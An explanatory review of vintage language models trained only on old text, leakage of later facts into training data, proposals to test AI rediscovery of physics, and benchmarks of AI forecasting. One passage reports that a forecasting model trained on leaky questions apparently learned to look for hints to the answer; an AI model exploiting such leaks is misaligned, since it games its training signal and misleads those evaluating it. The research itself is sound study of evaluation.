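Fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names can make its answers sound Victorian, but its weights still hold what it learned about the twentieth century. Prompting a modern model to pretend it lives in the past doesn't remove its later knowledge either. If asked to forecast from November 2019, it might use that knowledge to bring up remote work, even without mentioning a pandemic.

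Researchers can avoid this by training a model from scratch on text written before a chosen date. The researcher Owain Evans named these "vintage language models". They allow unusually clean tests of generalisation, because researchers can test them on later events that should be absent from their training data. If a model trained on text from before 1931 writes a correct Python program, it can't have copied the program from the web.

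### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because that was as far as the US public domain extended. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on web pages.

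The twin did better on standard tests overall, although the two scored similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. On tests of knowledge, removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects account for some of the rest.

A test's wording can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and other models on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most likely ending to a short description. Guessing would score 25%. Removing questions on topics from after 1913 made little difference. They then had another model rewrite some of the questions in older prose, so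 that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on web text, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. The rewriting had no significant effect on talkie.

### Writing Python without having seen a computer

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program from examples in the prompt. They showed the models randomly chosen Python functions, then gave them problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked.

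The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. For example, when the prompt contained a function that encodes text with a shift cipher of five places, talkie wrote the decoder by copying the encoder and changing the plus sign before the 5 to a minus.

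Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. The scoring makes that hard to judge, because a model with a 1% chance of making the right edit on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts. Still, talkie had no Python programs from its training to copy, so it must have adapted what was in the prompt.

### Surprisal by date

Researchers measure how unexpected the future is to a vintage model by computing its surprisal for short descriptions of dated events. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 entries from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Average surprisal rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

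Luo and colleagues repeated the test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. Their prompt asked the model what it thought of each event, and they measured bits per byte only on the event's description and year.

They included two smaller vintage models, GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM (which trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875), and a modern one, Llama 3.1.

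| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, earlier events | Bits per byte, later events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

For a 100-byte description, talkie's increase is 47 bits, so the model assigns a typical later event a probability about 100 trillion times lower than a typical earlier one. Llama's surprisal stayed roughly flat over the periods in which the vintage models' surprisal rose, as would be expected if its training data covered those events. Llama's ratio of 1.42 is based on only 38 events after its own cutoff.

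Descriptions of events after the cutoff also contain words from after the cutoff, such as "television". *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measured the effect of vocabulary separately, using models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. In matched sentences, the largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period. Modern Polish models didn't show this gap. A model trained only on old text may therefore assign a low probability to a sentence because of its vocabulary, even if the event it describes was easy to predict.

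### A gradual rise that starts too early

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, examined the surprisal method more closely, using a model with 983 million parameters trained on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The main test text was a set of court annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927, which narrate 1645 to 1911 in order. Their language is therefore much more uniform than that of a list of events from different centuries. Because some years are harder for any model to predict, Liu also divided the model's surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same passages.

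| Decade narrated | Surprisal relative to the modern model |
|---|---|
| 1770s | 0.88 |
| 1790s | 0.95 |
| 1820s | 1.04 |
| 1830s | 1.10 |
| 1840s | 1.20 |
| 1850s | 1.31 |

The relative surprisal was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four other modern models, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01. But the rise began decades before 1840, with no jump at that date. Several models trained on older Chinese text without an 1840 cutoff also showed a rise, with ratios of 1.09 to 1.20. One of them was trained on the test annals themselves.

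The rise in surprisal starts early because the court chronicles that dominate the model's later material stop in 1820. Officials didn't compile those of the next reign until 1856. To confirm this, Liu trained two smaller models on the same books and gave one of them an extra 2.7% of text, mainly the later court chronicles. Their surprisal differed by no more than 2% in any decade up to the 1810s. In the 1820s, when the added chronicles begin, the model without them had 7% higher surprisal, and from the 1840s the difference was 10% to 20%. The added text removed only about half of the rise after 1840, and Liu could not fully explain the rest.

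Surprisal therefore tracks how well the training data cover the sources of the test text, and a surprisal curve alone can't establish a model's cutoff date. Surprisal doesn't measure foresight either, because to show that a model anticipated an event, researchers would also have to show that it gave less probability to comparable events that never happened. Questions about future events avoid this problem, since the outcome shows which forecast was better.

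### How later text gets in

When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933, so this information must have come from text written after the cutoff. The model dated two of the laws to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. It also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

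The developers had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases. Levine and colleagues explain that later text can still get in when a modern document is misdated or a modern edition of an old book adds an introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The library's records dated every volume by the first year of the series, so a later volume that described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter. For the same reason, an early version of the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

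Old Chinese books are harder to date because the digital collections give at best a dynasty. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given the names of the Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model correctly continued with the first character of the next reign's name. After Liu rebuilt the collection, that character fell from first to 203rd in the model's ranking. An audit still found some later material.

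Leakage is also hard to measure. Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events, counting an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and a true detail that wasn't in the question. The better chat version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% is only limited evidence that little leaked, because a model that can't recall most of what it was meant to learn will also fail to recall most of what leaked. The chat version of talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events and, to one decimal place, 0.0% of later ones, despite what it had learned about Roosevelt.

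A few stray facts about the 1930s in the training data hardly affect a test of Python programming. They matter more in a test of whether a model can rediscover something, because a single footnote written after the cutoff might contain the answer.

### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. This would test the model on an idea that nobody had written down by then, and its answer could be checked against Einstein's theory. In March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly proposed testing models on recent discoveries that they could not yet know about.

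A more detailed proposal, the Einstein Test, requires developers to submit their system and its training method before experts choose a historical breakthrough. The system then receives what was known before the breakthrough and a description of the problems scientists faced at the time. It can request experimental results, which a team supplies if the experiments were feasible in that period. To pass, it must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

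Even with perfectly clean training text, it is hard to decide what to tell the model. The person describing the open problems knows which of them turned out to matter and has to avoid revealing it. The choice of date also changes what the test measures. Einstein had the central idea of general relativity, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907 and published it before 1911. The training data of a model trained on German physics journals up to 1911 could therefore include it. Such a model would not have to come up with the idea, but it would still face the formidable task of turning it into a theory.

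### Hla's pre-1900 physics model

Michael Hla tried a smaller version of such a test with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters that trained on 22 billion tokens. As Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* explains, the prompts presented observations that nineteenth-century physics could not account for, and the model had to reason about why its physics failed. One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons, but the energy of each depends on the light's colour. Einstein's explanation in 1905 was that light arrives in packets of energy $hf$, where $f$ is its frequency and $h$ is a constant, so an electron that needs energy $W$ to escape leaves with at most

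$$E_{\max}=hf-W$$

Hla first trained the model further on physics texts and then fine-tuned it on conversations (32,489 pairs, according to Hla's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*). The last stage was reinforcement learning on the physics problems. The best-scoring version at this point got 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation. Hla describes it as an earlier milestone, names a later version as the best, and warns that it should be expected to do well only on physics prompts.

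A score of 0.58 does not show that the model rediscovered quantum theory, because the physics texts ran up to 1905. Max Planck had proposed in 1900 that hot bodies exchange energy in fixed amounts, which solved another of the problems in the test. Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that the standard base model's training data also included some text from after 1900, and presents a stricter version that starts from a cleaner base model.

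The rewards could be another source of leakage. If they favour explanations that later physics confirmed, each reward gives the model a little information about the right answer, even if the training text contains none. Levine and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they used Claude, a modern model, to grade talkie's replies. They had tried to keep the chat version free of modern influence, but after this training a smaller version wrote its answers as numbered lists, like a web article.

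### Zahavy's argument about the jump

Hla's prompts gave the model evidence that something was wrong. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had almost no such evidence when he developed general relativity, and that a language model therefore could not have made the discovery.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. If every bean in the bag is white, we can deduce that the next one we draw will be white. If we draw many beans and all are white, we infer by induction that the whole bag is white. If we find white beans on the table next to the bag, we may guess that they came from it. This is abduction, the invention of an explanation.

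Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He thinks a modern one could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might have avoided a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. The difficulty is finding those assumptions, which can't be deduced because deduction starts from them. Zahavy argues that too little data existed to find them by induction.

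The one known failure of Newton's theory of gravity was in the orbit of Mercury, which turned slightly faster than predicted. The discrepancy was 43 arcseconds per century, or about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, less than one part in 12 million of a full circle. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce. Zahavy expects that if it had tried to remove the rest, it would have added an unseen planet, as astronomers of the time did, because curved space makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

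Zahavy says Einstein reached his central idea by imagining what a person falling from a roof would feel. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* distinguishes this from ordinary abduction, such as a doctor's choice among known diseases. Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, but he says they are structurally incapable of the harder kind, which he calls "manipulative abduction", because they have no physical experience. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

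### Objections and newer evidence

The argument about prediction error applies to a system that learns from planetary positions, like the transformer that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law. But a language model learns from what physicists wrote, including their disagreements. Zahavy says Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which worked through fields. He also thinks an AI could plausibly find such a conflict in the scientific literature. If so, the missing error signal is not much of an obstacle, and the argument depends on the claim that finding a contradiction is different from finding the right way to resolve it.

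The evidence for a structural limit is weaker. Einstein's recollections describe how he found the idea, but they don't show that finding it requires a body. Textbooks also explain the thought experiment in words. The writer Ian Leslie, who is sympathetic to Zahavy, suggests that such leaps come instead from the deep convictions that often guide great scientists, such as Einstein's belief that the universe is a unified whole. In learning theory, such a conviction is an inductive bias. A network could have one too, though nobody knows how to choose the right one in advance.

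Recent work in physics bears on the claim but doesn't settle it. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes four physicists who had been stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Proposing an answer nobody had written down is more than deduction from known results. But one of the physicists, Andrew Strominger, had deliberately chosen a problem they understood well enough to state clearly, and the answer fitted within existing theory.

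The Russian report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a broader test on 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, though the researchers initially marked several of its answers wrong because of their own mistakes. The problems required known methods rather than new principles. According to the report, models are still worse at choosing an important question than at solving one with a checkable answer.

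The closest case to a new foundation is an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, released in November 2026, which Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked on extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems introduced by the AI and that the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". A human physicist also led the work, so even if the theory turned out to be right, it would be hard to tell whether the new idea came from the physicist or the AI.

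Frontier systems have also proved famous conjectures in mathematics, but someone else had already posed the questions. All of these systems were trained on text that includes modern physics, and all had extensive training beyond prediction. So although they are far more capable than any vintage model, they can't provide the clean test Hassabis has in mind.

### What small models can show

Vintage models could provide that test, but so far they are too weak for us to conclude much from their failures. Luo and colleagues found that the chat version of GPT-1900 correctly recalled only 5.6% of events from before its cutoff. A model that learned so little of the history in its training data probably learned little of the physics either.

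Transcription quality is part of the problem, since everything from before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on transcriptions from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts. In Kocur's sample of Polish passages, 45% were too damaged for a person to correct.

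There is also much less of this text. The modern model OLMo-3-7B trained on about 22 times as many tokens as talkie, yet it failed most school mathematics problems after its first stage of training. If a model trained on that much clean text can't reliably do school mathematics, a smaller or worse-trained model's failure to find general relativity is no evidence that next-token prediction can't lead to discoveries. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be weaker than GPT-4, which struggled with uncommon shift ciphers.

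A success would be more informative than a failure, even from a small model, if researchers could rule out leakage in both the text and the rewards. To learn something from a failure, they could give the same problem to the web-trained twin. If the twin was trained on explanations of relativity and still can't work out what a person in a falling lift would observe, then the vintage model probably failed mainly because of its size rather than its cutoff date.

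## Forecasting real events

Present-day models also have cutoff dates, and later events should be missing from their training data, as the Second World War is from talkie's. Researchers can therefore test them on the future by asking how likely an event is, waiting to see whether it happens, and scoring the answer. Unlike the surprisal of historical events, this score measures foresight. But most forecasting systems use post-trained models, search the news and often average several answers, so a good score may depend heavily on these additions to the basic predictor.

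### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same three questions:

| Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
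| No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.137 | | 0.167 |

Lower is better, so Anna wins despite her poor answer to the third question. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If an event's true probability is $p$, a forecast of $f$ has an expected score of

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, like the entropy in log loss. The other term is zero only when $f=p$, so under both measures forecasters expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. The two measures treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is about 10 bits and has no maximum.

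Raw scores are misleading when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose lower scores are better, and Anna scores 0.06 on easy questions where the price on a betting market would have scored 0.05, while Ben scores 0.17 on hard ones where the market would have scored 0.20. Anna's raw score is much better, but she did slightly worse than the market and Ben did better than it. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test of AI forecasters, adjusts scores for question difficulty, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* When a question has no market price, the benchmark estimates its difficulty from how well many forecasters did on it, allowing for how good those forecasters were.

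### Pastcasting and its leaks

Live tests take weeks or months to produce a result, so many researchers instead use "pastcasting", also called backtesting. They ask about past events whose outcomes are known and try to restrict the system to information from before the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways information about the outcome can still reach the system.

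The choice of questions in a test can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a test in 2025 includes that question, the answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a yes could not yet be confirmed. In one existing benchmark, at least 3.8% of the questions had settled early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

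Questions written from news reports have a related problem, since reporters mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that collection right.

Search results are another source of leaks. A website may update a page but keep its old date, and a search engine ranks old pages using more recent data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

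Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured the effect. In September 2026 they recorded what four search services returned for 150 open market questions, repeating the searches every two days. After the outcomes were known, they reran some of the searches for 60 questions, with filters that were supposed to exclude later pages. They then had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the results:

| Search results | Questions where the results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
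|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, rerun with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, rerun with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, rerun with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for live results is mostly facts that were already public and mistakes by the AI judge. Leaks in the filtered results made the same model's forecasts look extraordinarily accurate.

The outcome may also be in a model's training data. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, cite evidence that a model told to forget later events does not forecast like one that was never trained on them. Stated cutoff dates are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting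 that month. This could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

Careful pastcasting is still possible. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave AI agents an archive of pages captured before the forecast date, along with live web pages screened by another model. The screening model was given neither the question nor the answer, so it could screen pages only by their timing. However, the researchers could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the 287 questions.

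### ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026

ForecastBench avoids these leaks by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced it with an automated system that collects questions from nine sources and releases a new set every two weeks. There are two kinds:

- Dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures. One, from late September 2025, asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average for the past year.
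- Market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

In July 2024 the researchers put 200 questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who had consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model. Even with access to news and the market's forecasts, the best models did about as well as the median forecast from the public.

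By October 2025 many models were forecasting more accurately than the public. The best, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The benchmark had by then begun to accept systems from outside teams. In January 2026, two of these tied for second place behind the superforecasters, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how they worked. The AI company xAI gave a preview of Grok 4.20 search tools and a Python interpreter, had it make eight forecasts, and averaged them. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a longer process:

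1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. The system retrieves pages and keeps those that are recent and relevant.
3. Several models make forecasts, using o3 and GPT-5 in that version.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.
5. If a market price exists and differs a lot from that probability, a model reconsiders the forecast.

The fifth step alone improved the score by nearly 0.01.

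In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and an improved version of Cassi's system had now ranked above them on market questions. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment because many concern one-off events.

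"Parity" here means that the data showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the systems and the superforecasters. A test of the hypothesis that they were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't rule out a difference, and the Institute acknowledged that many of the error ranges overlap substantially.

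The Institute also acknowledged that it last surveyed superforecasters in 2024. The new systems and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results from it seem to have appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has criticised the comparison several times. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the superforecasters still led clearly on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8. These figures use the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score $B$ to a scale where higher is better:

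$$100\,(1-\sqrt{B})$$

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50. The lead had reversed by the end of June, and in August Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

Most of Good Judgment's other objections apply whoever is ahead. The superforecasters answered many questions in a short time, mostly alone, although research on superforecasting has found that teams do better. They couldn't update their forecasts as news came in. The AI developers have since had two years to study the types of question, which were new to the superforecasters. The benchmark also includes only yes-or-no questions, while the company's clients often need a range of possible values.

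Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published after the July report, adds that some market questions are really questions about a dataset, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on the same kind of decision, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

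The benchmark also favours the humans by comparing a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, since a group's median usually beats most of its members. A reader raised this objection in the comments on a forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The objection is weaker for systems like Cassi's, which also combine several forecasts.

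In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch proposes, on behalf of Good Judgment, a direct contest with AI companies in which both sides get the same questions, starting time and information. He says no AI company has accepted. The closest contest so far is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and machines. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and argues that they don't prove equality.

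### The market price in the prompt

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, forecasters receive the market price for each market question. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that several models copied the price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasting entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions, with the market price. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

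Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Tested on their own, they beat the market with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers testing them individually fair because other people had already singled them out. But p-values this low would be unremarkable for the best two of 527 entries if someone had picked them after seeing the scores.

The test was also stricter than its description. Forecasters received a price that was ten days old, while the adjusted score compares them with the price on the day their forecasts were due. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying either one:

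| Forecaster | Brier score relative to the newer price | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Copies the newer price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

The analysis shows that anyone who copied the price could get most of the leaders' high scores on market questions, but "none beat the price they were given" goes slightly too far. The superforecasters had the price too, and one of them wrote that 36% seemed "about right". Their result also depends on only 57 settled market questions.

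Dominus also found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points between April and August, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The index adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, and that average had risen. The rise shrinks the gaps between forecasters but can't change their order, so it doesn't explain how Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters. A newer version of the system had a better adjusted score.

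The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that entries on the main leaderboard have tools and can look up prices themselves, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. It had also disclosed the copying, and it keeps a separate leaderboard, which it plans to retire, for models that receive no prices. Dominus accepts most of this and mainly objects to people repeating the parity claim without the Institute's caveats. But Good Judgment's complaint that the July report didn't mention copying is fair, because someone who read only that report could not tell how much of the winning system's performance came from market prices.

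### Questions unlike the usual ones

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* starts from the view that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard forecasting questions, and discusses how far this extends to other kinds. One important kind is conditional, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a certain party won an election. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind superforecasters and expected it to improve gradually.

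Forecasts of AI progress are also weak, whether made by people or machines. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, but AI solved one. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. This method works well while the future resembles the past, but poorly when a trend speeds up. The weather model trained without strong cyclones underestimated Hurricane Lee in much the same way.

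### Training a model on outcomes

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast events using questions that other models had written from news articles. The answer to each question is a name or place, such as the person who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. Yes-or-no questions make the reward a noisy training signal, because a model that reasons badly still has an even chance of earning it.

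The training data started as about 248,000 articles and 745,000 candidate questions, of which 52,183 were kept. More than 40% of the selected questions gave away the answer, so another model rewrote the parts that did. A model trained without this cleaning became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

For each question, the model gives an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is correct. The researchers adapted the Brier score to reward both:

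$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $2pq-q^2$. This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. On a hard question, finding a better answer that raises $p$ from 1% to 5% therefore adds only 0.0024 to the expected reward, so training does little to encourage the model to search for one. In their experiments, this reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, while rewarding only correct answers made the probabilities less reliable. They added the two rewards together.

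The trained model has 8 billion parameters, and its accuracy and calibration were competitive with those of much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) Calibration also improved on unrelated tests. The model's weights dated from April 2025, and it could search only an offline archive of news from at least a month before each question's resolution date, so leakage is less of a worry than in most pastcasting. But the test questions also came from news reports, so the bias towards events that reporters found worth covering remains.

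### Forecasts that contradict each other

A system that answers each question separately may give a candidate a 30% chance of winning by at least one point and a 40% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, proposed using such contradictions to evaluate forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes.

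Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to remove logical inconsistencies between forecasts. For each ForecastBench question, they generated its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of weaker and stronger versions. GPT-5.1 answered them all using web search. A smaller model trained for this task then revised each probability based on the whole group of forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

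| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the weaker-and-stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest set of consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to fix the contradictions | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two rows show that a system can be perfectly consistent without being much more accurate. In the election example, changing both forecasts to 35% removes the contradiction but adds no information about the candidate. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The searches relied on a date filter, so the absolute scores may be too good, but every method used the same kind of filtered search.

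### Numerical time series

Some developers train general models on many series of numbers, such as sales, traffic and electricity use, and then have them continue a new series. Unlike the weather models, these models don't specialise in one system. Karger and colleagues cite several, but note that many important questions have no series to extend, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years. A benchmark for these models can overlap with their training data even if that data doesn't include the test series. For example, training on one city's electricity use during the lockdowns of March 2020 gives a model a strong hint about what happened in a neighbouring city. A score on old data is therefore hard to interpret without a full list of the training series and their dates. Testing on numbers recorded after the model's release ensures that it has trained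 on neither the test data nor related series from the same period.

### How much comes from the predictor

Wang and colleagues ran the same models with and without search, which makes it possible to separate the two. The percentages here show how much of the squared error of a constant 50% forecast each model removed, calculated from its Brier Index:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
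| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 27% |

Search accounts for about a third of the total improvement for Claude Opus 5.5 and four-fifths for Kimi K3. The models that read the most pages gained the most, while Claude read less than one page per question. An archive that could not contain later information provided about four-fifths of the average gain, so leaks of that information were not the main reason search helped.

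The models' forecasts were less informative on other questions. Without search results, no model beat a constant forecast of 50% in Tao and colleagues' test, which left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%. Li and colleagues gave models only the text of 3,000 market questions. On questions settled after the training cutoffs, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a forecaster who knew only how often the answer was yes. The newer Claude versions were no better than the older ones, and one was slightly worse.

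The quality of the search can matter more than the choice of model. When Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash results from different search services, its Brier score varied by up to 0.043, while four models given the same results differed by at most 0.027. In cases where the models did much worse than the market, an AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missing public information as to misreading. In one case of misreading, every model read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 ships in a week when the question required more than 225, yet three of them put the chance between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

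It is not yet clear whether search is enough for models to match the market. Every model that Tao and colleagues tested did worse than the market. Wang and colleagues found that the leading agents did about as well as the market, but they tested them on only 54 questions. Those agents chose their own searches and could make up to 100 tool calls per question, while Tao and colleagues gave every model the same recorded search results.

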